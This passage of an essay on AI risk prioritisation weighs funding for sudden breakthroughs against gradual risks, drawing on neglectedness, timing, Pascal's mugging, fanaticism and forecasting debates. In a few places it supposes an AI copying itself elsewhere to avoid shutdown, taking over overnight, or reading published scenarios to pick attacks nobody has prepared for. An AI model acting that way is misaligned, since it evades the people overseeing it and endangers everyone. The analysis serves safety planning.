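Some projects need a known minimum amount of resources before they achieve anything. Suppose the wildcard needs 20 units, perhaps for a laboratory and a full staff. The team of five would only bring the total from 2 to 7, so it should work on the trend-based risk. A funder with 50 units could pass the minimum and might reasonably choose the wildcard. Four teams of five could also reach the minimum together, so small teams that are right to avoid the wildcard when acting alone could be making a mistake if they all avoid it when they could coordinate.

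Political campaigns often need a minimum level of support to achieve anything. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that winning over one more voter changes nothing unless the campaign reaches a majority. A campaign for a law restricting dangerous AI experiments might therefore have very low returns for years and then very high ones. If nobody knows how much support the law needs, expected returns are smoother, because each extra supporter might be decisive. The minimum is a serious obstacle mainly when people know what it is and that they are far below it.

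The same essay raises a problem with treating a small $x$ as a reason to fund a risk. If other funders are well informed and want the same things, they will already have put their money where it does the most good. They may leave a risk with 2 units because they know its $k$ is tiny. In the extreme case, where everyone has the same information and values, the causes with no funding are the worst ones.

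That is a good reason to ask why so few people are preparing for a sudden breakthrough. The essay recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact. At least one such reason applies here, since some organisations' ranking rules exclude a sudden breakthrough because nobody can measure it yet, and this doesn't show that preparation is useless. The small amount of effort so far is still some evidence of a low $k$, because some people have looked at the problem and found nothing promising to do.

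### Counting the effort still to come

The $x$ in the formula should include work that other people will do before the risk arrives. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used this point to compare AI safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived by 2035 with work that would help if it arrived between 2035 and 2085. Early arrival seemed much less likely, but it would leave less time for anyone to work on safety, so each unit of work might be more valuable.

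If work done today has no effect on how much others do later, the comparison is:

$$\frac{\text{value of work for early arrival}}{\text{value of work for late arrival}}=\frac{p_E}{p_L}\times\frac{n_E}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_E}$$

Here $n$ is how relevant today's work would be when AI arrives, and $r$ is the total effort each problem will have received by then. Researchers at the institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so by this estimate work for the less likely scenario is roughly three times as valuable.

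The result reverses if early work attracts more people to the field. Cotton-Barratt modelled this by assuming that effort on both problems grows exponentially, so that a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much effort each problem has received so far. The researchers' median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much as early arrival, so the value of work for early arrival relative to late arrival rises from 0.22 to $0.22\times3$, or about 0.66. This makes work for late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

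Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models, and is hesitant to take either at face value. The individual estimates differed enough to change the answer. Estimates of the ratio of total effort, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30. The firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one should often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. The models also gave weak support for putting more effort into preparing for early arrival.

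A sudden breakthrough could still come late, for example in 2060 after decades of preparation. But suddenness also limits how much others will do, because no warning prompts them to do more, whereas a visible and growing danger attracts money and staff. Suppose effort on the trend-based risk will reach 1,000 units before the worst harm, while effort on the wildcard stays at 2. The next unit should then go to the wildcard unless its $k$ is below 0.3% of the trend-based risk's. If the wildcard attracts 50 units, the threshold is 7.5%.

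Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid work on unlikely scenarios because it will very likely look like a waste afterwards, whatever its value. If a scenario with a 1% chance does not happen, the chance will probably seem in hindsight to have been effectively zero. That makes it hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for it. The 20-year window in the 2015 analysis ends in 2035, and some forecasters, including Scott Alexander, now put the chance of arrival within it at about even or higher. Most people had treated this as the less likely case, so the researchers who prepared for it early no longer look foolish.

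### Whether the work can wait

The economist Robin Hanson argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, that effort on a risk may be worth more later. People who wait will know more about the systems they have to control, and the money they save can grow in the meantime. He therefore expects that, for most problems, it is best to wait until they appear in a substantial form.

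Hanson allows an exception for a local intelligence explosion, in which one project would leap ahead of the world without warning. People could influence the outcome only beforehand, and they would have to start now because they would not know when it was coming. He calls this argument perfectly plausible if the scenario is, but he thinks that people overestimate the scenario's probability.

The probability depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it arrives next year, which Hanson agrees is high enough to do something about. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take a few decades, and the chance next year is close to zero.

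In 2017 Hanson had gone further, arguing that the possibility of a local explosion is the main reason to worry about AI risk so early. The other reason he gave was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. Companies usually have good reasons to keep control of their own systems, and law, competition and social norms restrain those that do not. He concluded that early work on AI risk is worth much less if a local explosion is improbable.

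Hanson ranks AI risk low because a sudden explosion is unlikely, but on his reasoning the possibility of one also justifies whatever early work there should be. Someone who accepts that reasoning and has money to spend on AI risk this year should spend it on preparing for a sudden explosion or save it, rather than spend it on a gradual danger.

Saving is less attractive if many others will spend heavily later. At 5% growth a year, one unit of money becomes about 2.7 units in twenty years. If total effort on the risk has grown tenfold by then, each unit does a tenth as much good under logarithmic returns, so saving achieves about a quarter of what spending the original unit today would have. Money may also be a poor substitute for time, though Hanson has argued that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, and that safety does not seem to need a fixed amount of time. Critics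 replied that fifty ordinary physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that adding programmers to a project does not speed it up much.

Hanson's case for waiting was strongest if AI was far off. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. That timeline is very hard to defend now that AI agents can complete a day's worth of skilled programming and break into computer networks. By Hanson's own test, several risks that follow from current trends have already appeared in a substantial form, so the chance of a sudden breakthrough is no longer the only reason to start safety work. His argument can still apply to more speculative gradual risks, such as the slow loss of human influence over government.

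Hanson also suggested that people study each future scenario roughly in proportion to its likelihood, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". In the invented example, likelihood alone would give the wildcard about 6% of the attention. If the kicker is the full tenfold difference in stakes, the wildcard's share rises to 40%, as it does under the formula with equal $k$. Hanson did not say how large the kicker should be, and he thought AI already took up far too much of futurists' attention.

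### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

In a 2023 talk, written up by Alexander Saeri as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed concentrating on the scenarios in which action can change the result. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, AI almost certainly turns out fine whatever people do. In a "shipwreck" scenario, catastrophe is almost certain. Careful action makes the difference only in a "tightrope" scenario. Garfinkel advised people to act mostly as if they are in a tightrope scenario, whatever its probability.

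In the formula, $k$ is close to zero for the bumper and shipwreck scenarios. A team preparing for a sudden breakthrough should therefore spend little time on one that puts a hostile superintelligence in charge overnight. It should still plan for breakthroughs that take weeks or months, or that come from a laboratory willing to stop, because those are not hopeless.

But the probability of the tightrope still matters for deciding how much effort the whole risk deserves. Suppose nine tenths of the wildcard's 2% consists of breakthroughs nobody could do anything about. Then only the remaining 0.2% counts towards the value of the work, so the wildcard's share of the budget drops from 40% to about 6%. Garfinkel's advice helps people choose a plan once they are working on a risk, but it gives them no reason to choose that risk over one with a more probable tightrope.

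Few outcomes are completely settled in advance. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) replaces the three scenarios with a continuous scale, the chance $q$ that things go well without extra work. Forethought assumes that a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds, the logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, by the same amount, $\alpha$. This raises the chance of success by about $\alpha q(1-q)$. The increase is largest when $q$ is 50%, and about 1/25 as large when $q$ is 1% or 99%.

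People are usually unsure what $q$ is. Averaging over their uncertainty gives:

$$\alpha\left[\bar q(1-\bar q)-\text{Var}(q)\right]$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average estimate and the variance measures how spread out the possibilities are. Someone who is sure the chance is 50% gets 0.25 in the brackets. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% has the same average but gets only about 0.01. Their effort does much less good because the result is probably settled already.

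That is an extreme case, though. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent near-total ignorance, also puts extra weight near 0 and 1, but it only halves the value of effort. When Forethought applied the model to the chance that a surviving civilisation reaches a mostly great future, the value of effort fell by about 60%. Forethought found such reductions surprisingly small. So a vague suspicion that a breakthrough would be either harmless or hopeless justifies lowering $k$ by a factor of two or three, but not treating it as zero.

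#### Convenient assumptions

Planners who consider only scenarios where action helps may start to assume whatever would make their favourite plan work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity's chances are very poor, warned against planning around "comfortable improbabilities". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish replied with an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game, and play as if one of them is coming.

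Readers of the essay objected that people facing AI, unlike a card player who knows what is in the deck, do not know all their chances of success and may ruin some they have not noticed. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make this sort of assumption about once, and added that anyone who makes one a couple of times is living in a fantasy world.

The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose a plan for a sudden breakthrough works only if the laboratory notices the breakthrough within days, the AI has not copied itself elsewhere, and the government can order a shutdown in time. If each condition has an independent 20% chance of being met, the plan works in 0.8% of cases. Ladish answers by distinguishing assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that must go right in any successful outcome. The distinction is useful, but a planner can easily mistake one for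 the other. It seems safer to write down a probability for each assumption and multiply them into the estimate.

Plans for gradual progress can have the same fault. Google DeepMind stresses that preparing for arbitrary jumps would take a lot of resources. This is a reason to plan for smooth progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be smooth.

### Likelier risks can be harder to reduce

The invented example has so far given the trend-based risk an equal or higher $k$. That is probably right for work like patching hospital computers, but other trend-based risks may be much harder to reduce. In an online discussion, Garfinkel said that the more gradual AI progress is, the more important lasting instability and inescapable bad situations become relative to alignment failures. But he thought alignment was probably more tractable, because some amount of technical research, possibly a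 very large amount, would presumably solve it. Escaping an arms race might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and no amount of research may be able to produce them.

If $k$ is ten times lower for the trend-based risk than for the wildcard, the best split in the example becomes 13% for the trend-based risk and 87% for the wildcard, which has a 2% chance of happening. Garfinkel found it at least plausible that researchers should focus on sudden scenarios even if they are unlikely, but he was uneasy about this conclusion and had not fully worked out why. He was more confident that people should put more effort into finding out how tractable the different risks are.

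His comparison does not automatically favour a sudden breakthrough. Alignment can fail even under gradual progress, where researchers can test their methods on existing systems. They cannot test methods on a kind of AI that does not exist yet, so research on a sudden breakthrough could also have a low $k$.

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding criticises what he sees as a tendency among some people to move rather quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that the best work is technical research on a fast takeoff, in which AI advances greatly in a short time. AI could also become dominant over many decades, or through a whole economy of machines growing together, and it would be no less important in either case.

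Vinding doubts that more is at stake in fast scenarios, which some people give as a reason to concentrate on them. A gradual process could also end with bad values permanently in control, and people may have a better chance of preventing that, and of avoiding accidental harm, when change is slow. If the stakes in the invented example are equal, the wildcard's share falls from 40% to about 6%, even with equal $k$. A higher $k$ for the slow scenario would reduce it further.

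Another argument for prioritizing sudden breakthroughs is that influencing the single AI system that ends up in charge would achieve far more than influencing one system among thousands. Vinding replies that people would have to identify that system in advance, and could easily pick the wrong one. Laws, institutions and widely shared values affect many systems at once, so work on those might have a similarly large effect without requiring anyone to pick the right system. He argues only that it is far from obvious that sudden scenarios deserve more effort than slow ones, not that slow ones deserve more.

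Some projects reduce both kinds of risk, so their benefits should be added together. Suppose the team of five helps hospitals, and each unit of its work is also half as useful against the wildcard as a unit of dedicated preparation. With 100 units of work already in place on the likelier risk and 2 on the wildcard, the hospital project is the better choice if the wildcard's $k$ is below 6% of the likelier risk's $k$, instead of 3%. The threshold rises only modestly because so few people work on the wildcard that dedicated preparation remains very valuable if it works at all.

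## When a small or poorly known probability may be set aside

The comparisons between the wildcard and the trend-based risk all multiply a small probability by large stakes. Some critics say that a small enough probability should count as zero, however large the stakes. Others say that nobody knows the probability of a sudden breakthrough well enough to multiply it by anything. These views are hard to hold together, because someone who thinks the estimates are worthless has no basis for saying that the probability is below a threshold.

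### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The best-known warning about tiny probabilities is the robbery story in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal but has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him and the offer is worth 100 in expectation, so he pays.

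Most people think Pascal should have kept his wallet, but it is hard to say where his reasoning goes wrong. One natural reply is that bigger promises are less believable, as Pascal himself says when the mugger first offers him money. But the mugger's final offer, 1,000 quadrillion happy days, is only 100 times larger than one that would have been exactly fair. To refuse it on these grounds, Pascal would have to think a magician is at least 100 times less likely to supply that many days than to supply 10 quadrillion, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

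Fanaticism is the view that Pascal is right in principle: for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, some finite gain is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure gain.

The problem also arises without magic, as in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger uses published research on human extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with an average of a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion people could still live. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 quadrillion would then save one life in expectation. Someone who accepts this calculation could end up paying for schemes that are very unlikely to prevent extinction.

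### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose someone has a ticket for one more year of happy life and will die tonight without it. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and works about 99.8% of the time, and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the reward by ten and makes the ticket only a thousandth less likely to work. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket would give $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, so the person will almost certainly die tonight.

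A theory is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, if it recommends every trade of a reward for a much larger but slightly less likely one. A theory is timid if it allows someone to refuse a slightly less likely reward no matter how much larger that reward is. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do.

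Timid theories also have strange consequences. Suppose that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose we then change the 10% chance so that in 99 of every 100 cases where it succeeds, it saves 10,000 people, and in the remaining case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, we have a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise save no one. If every change was an improvement, this must be better than the original chance, which contradicts the starting assumption.

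The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas reply that, on this view, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would matter little if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, also finds that if people's wellbeing adds up but its total value has a limit, the theory can imply that we should take a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

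Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that fanaticism is the better option because people who reject it may have to let their choice between two charities depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. They may even have to choose one charity while knowing that they would prefer the other once they learned such remote facts, whatever those facts turned out to be.

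Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that, on the same minimal assumptions, any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good, however certain. People who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible would still have to spend their lives looking for slightly better chances of it. A fanatic could avoid this conclusion if every action were exactly as likely to bring about infinite good as to prevent it, but Barrett thinks that would be suspiciously convenient.

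### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 2019, Bradley Monton defended a simpler rule, which is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero and then maximise expected value as usual. He called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would allow Pascal to refuse to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment.

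The main difficulty with a rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose someone is offered a 50% chance of ten more happy years. That probability is far above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Someone who treated each of these as a separate outcome would ignore the whole offer, which is why Beckstead and Thomas consider the common version of this rule fatally flawed.

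*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that people who ignore a risk also become indifferent to changes in it. If they ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000, they would see no value in reducing a 1 in 2,000 chance of human extinction to 1 in 2 million. They also would not care whether a disaster that unlikely killed a thousand people or everyone.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. It sets aside the best and worst results of a choice, up to a fixed total probability at each end, except to break ties. This removes the problem of description, because splitting a bad result into many versions does not change the total chance of something at least that bad. But they think it leads to an especially extreme form of timidity. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise threshold rule, including this one, either leads to verdicts much like the fanatic's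 or makes preferences circular.

Kosonen examines several versions of the view that small probabilities may be ignored and finds that people who follow them can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose Alice ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000. She prefers a 1% chance of saving a million people to saving one person for sure. She then learns that she will get her chosen option only if she wins a draw, which she has a 1 in 20 chance of winning. Her chance of saving a million people is now 1 in 2,000, which she ignores, so she prefers the 1 in 20 chance of saving one person.

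If Alice starts with the ticket for saving a million, she will pay a little to swap it for the other. If she then wins the draw, the 1% chance is above her threshold again, and she will pay to swap back. She ends up with her original ticket and less money. She could foresee this and refuse the first swap, but that would mean acting against her own ranking of the tickets. Kosonen considers this a difficult challenge for threshold rules, and concludes that any answer to the paradoxes of tiny probabilities requires giving up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

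A funder could be inconsistent in the same way even if no one tries to exploit it. It might back a safety project with a 1% chance of success once a necessary law has passed, but refuse to prepare the project while the law has only a 5% chance of passing.

### Whether a sudden breakthrough is improbable enough to ignore

The table compares the earlier figures for AI, which all cover five years, with two thresholds and Pascal's estimate. The naturalist Buffon proposed his threshold in the eighteenth century, after reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying in the next 24 hours.

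| Probability | Size |
|---|---|
| Middle of Paul Christiano's range, spread evenly over thirty years | 1 in 40 |
| The imagined leap at a small laboratory | 1 in 250 |
| Ernest Davis's upper limit for serious trouble from autonomous AI | 1 in 4,000 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Pascal's estimate for the mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

All three figures for AI are above both thresholds. Davis gave only an upper limit, so his actual estimate might be below Buffon's threshold, but it would have to be extraordinarily low to fall below Monton's. So a sudden breakthrough is not a Pascalian event on any of these estimates. Someone who chose a threshold such as 1% could still ignore it, but would also have to ignore many ordinary dangers that people insure against.

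The chance that one person's work changes the outcome is much smaller than the chance of the leap. Suppose the imagined leap would kill everyone, and the team of five could reduce its 1 in 250 chance by a hundredth of that amount. The team then has a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing the disaster, and each member's share of that is 1 in 125,000. Both are below Buffon's threshold, even though the chance of the leap is well above it. Kosonen distinguishes the probability of a catastrophe from the probability of making a difference, and a threshold rule can set aside the second but not the first.

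Applying the threshold to each person's contribution can give a different answer from applying it to the group's. If a hundred people each have a 1 in 125,000 chance of preventing the disaster, and their contributions add up, they have a 1 in 1,250 chance together. Under Buffon's rule, each person may do nothing, but the group should clearly act. Voting raises the same problem, since one vote hardly ever decides a national election. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that the case for working on such risks is not fundamentally different from the case for voting.

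The comparison works only if the chance of making a difference is about as large as a voter's. One way to check is to count only people alive now. For a member of the team of five, a 1 in 125,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth 64,000 lives in expectation, and taking that seriously doesn't require fanaticism. But if the work would reduce the probability of the leap by only a trillionth of its current value, it would save about 0.00003 lives in expectation among people alive now, or about 40 if we include ten quadrillion possible future people. A project that looks worthwhile only on the second calculation depends on a tiny probability of a vast gain, so its supporters must answer the objection to fanaticism.

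Another approach is to ignore possibilities because they are outlandish rather than because they are improbable. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek contrasts two cases. In one, a stranger offers to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. A deal with the warlord might be unlikely to work, but it requires no magic. A sudden breakthrough seems closer to the warlord's case, since even Steven Byrnes's version only requires people to discover a better method. Still, "outlandish" is vague, and sceptics may well apply it to a superintelligence that runs on a gaming graphics card.

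### How finely to divide the scenarios

A threshold can make a likely kind of event disappear from a plan. Suppose an analyst lists 100 independent wildcards, each with a 0.5% chance in the next five years, and ignores anything below 1%. The analyst will ignore all of them. But the chance that at least one happens is:

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx39\%$$

The plan assumes that nothing on the list will happen, and it has a 39% chance of being wrong.

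*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a page on AI Impacts, lists events that might happen before AGI arrives and affect how hard it is to make AI safe. They include a collapse in the price of energy, a leak from an AI company on the scale of Edward Snowden's from the US National Security Agency, the destruction of a major technology hub, and brain scans detailed enough to help researchers copy a human mind. Readers can enter a probability for each event and generate a random future. If they first round every small probability down to zero, the futures they generate will never include the events they rounded down.

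Kokotajlo used the button to check his own estimates, and once decided they were too high because the futures it produced were too crazy. He describes the preset probabilities he supplied as hasty guesses that took a few seconds each, so they are not good evidence about any particular event.

The button treats events as independent, which Kokotajlo considers a major limitation. A war between large countries, for example, would make sabotage and secret AI projects more likely. The table shows how much such connections matter for the 100 wildcards. In the common-cause case, there is a 10% chance of a turbulent period, during which each wildcard has a 4.1% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 0.1% chance, so each wildcard's overall chance is still 0.5%.

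| How the 100 wildcards are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 39% | 0.2% |
| Common cause | 18% | 6% |
| All happen or none do | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If wildcards share a common cause, a period with none is more likely than it would be if they were independent, but a period with several is about 30 times as likely. This matters for outcomes like Boaz Barak's "hot mess", where many problems combine. Kokotajlo suggests generating the future five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each step, so that an early war can affect the probabilities of later events.

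A plan can omit a sudden breakthrough in the same way if analysts list fifty possible new methods separately or divide the risk by time. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is small for a single day, but a person who faced that chance of death every day would have about a two in three chance of dying within thirty years.

It seems most useful to group scenarios that the same action would help with. Combining every scenario would not help a planner, because "something terrible happens somewhere" is nearly certain but doesn't suggest what to do. An emergency plan for losing control of an AI could apply to all fifty methods, so its planners should use their combined probability. A team that studies the safety of one hypothetical design should use the probability of that design alone. This is also why a probability threshold can seem reasonable for specialised research and unreasonable for general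 preparation.

### When nobody can estimate the probability well

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody has a sound way to make such estimates. They do not claim that the danger from AI is too improbable to matter.

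Car insurers can estimate the risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened before. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the risk from theory instead, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

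A forecaster's good track record does not show that their estimates of very rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overestimates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. But because the error affects only very rare events, it barely worsens the forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two apart under one common rule, and about a trillion under another.

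They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and under one scoring rule a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. These biases are plausible, but forecasters can also err in the other direction. Participants in the same tournament badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

The argument is weaker for a sudden breakthrough than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones happen often enough for forecasters to show skill. In this respect, a large jump in ability falls somewhere between a milestone and extinction. Forecasters can compare it with past jumps in technology, though none in general AI ability, and researchers could score forecasts of smaller jumps every year. What happens after a superintelligence arrives is much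 harder to forecast.

#### Whether ignoring a risk also assumes a probability

A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make matters worse.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and would reduce the damage from a sudden breakthrough by 1%. If the damage would be $100 billion, the project saves $1 billion when a breakthrough happens, so it is worth its cost if the chance of a breakthrough is above 1%. A funder who rejects the project as poor value is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if the funder refuses to estimate it.

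A rough estimate can be enough to decide whether a project is worthwhile. The figures in the earlier table run from 0.025% to 2.5% over five years, which is too wide a range to settle the question for the $10 million project. If the same project cost $100,000, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. Every figure in the table is higher than that, so someone who accepted the range could support the project without deciding which figure was right.

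Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a favourable calculation based on a guess does not justify restricting people's freedom. That is a reasonable standard for a ban on AI research, but it gives no reason to avoid cheap preparation that restricts nobody, such as their own "no regret" measures. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their argument mostly does not apply to a charity choosing between two projects.

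Another commenter pointed out that estimates of AI risk usually include an assumption about how hard people will work on safety, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1% because researchers are likely to find good protections in time, a funder can't use the 1% as a reason to stop paying those researchers. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but it is much less clear what "nobody intervenes" would mean for AI, since companies also make their systems more reliable and controllable in order to sell them.

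### Writing scenarios and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues think people can do better than guess even when a disaster has no precedent. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters, and that insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then judge how likely and costly each would be.

The US government already runs an exercise for terrorism insurance that could serve as a model. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The government gives insurers the wind speed and the area affected, and asks what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. The chance of a bomb at exactly that place and time is practically zero, but insurers still can't ignore terrorism, because the scenario stands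 for a whole class of attacks. Planners could use a story about one particular AI breakthrough in the same way.

In the AI version, an agency would publish each story with the underwriters' estimates, then repeat the process with a new one. Each new story adds a possible disaster that nobody had imagined to those that people have imagined but not yet seen. A disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and would cost $50 billion adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past events, and has a 20% chance of thinking of this one, will on average leave out $40 million of that.

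The stories should also include points where someone could have prevented the disaster. In a story about a sudden breakthrough, a laboratory might notice unusual test results, or a data centre might shut down an unfamiliar program. A government could then see which preparations would have helped, even if it did not trust the estimated probability.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, especially to the person who wrote it. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story may find it easier to decide that the event's probability is close to zero. But if they are as alarmed as the writers, the process could make a regulator overreact, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

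The method probably does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, which they can work out from the value of buildings and the number of workers. The exercise does not test whether they can judge the probability of something that has never happened. Underwriters would have no more past cases of superintelligence than anyone else, so the method is likely to be better at estimating the damage from a given breakthrough than at estimating how probable that breakthrough is.

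The mathematical model also assumes that disasters occur independently, but an attack on a power grid could disrupt transport and banking, and one newly discovered method could lead to a series of attacks. Carpenter and colleagues say analysts could adjust the model for this. A harder problem is that a hostile AI might read the published scenarios and choose something people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer people could then check the estimates or use the scenarios to prepare.
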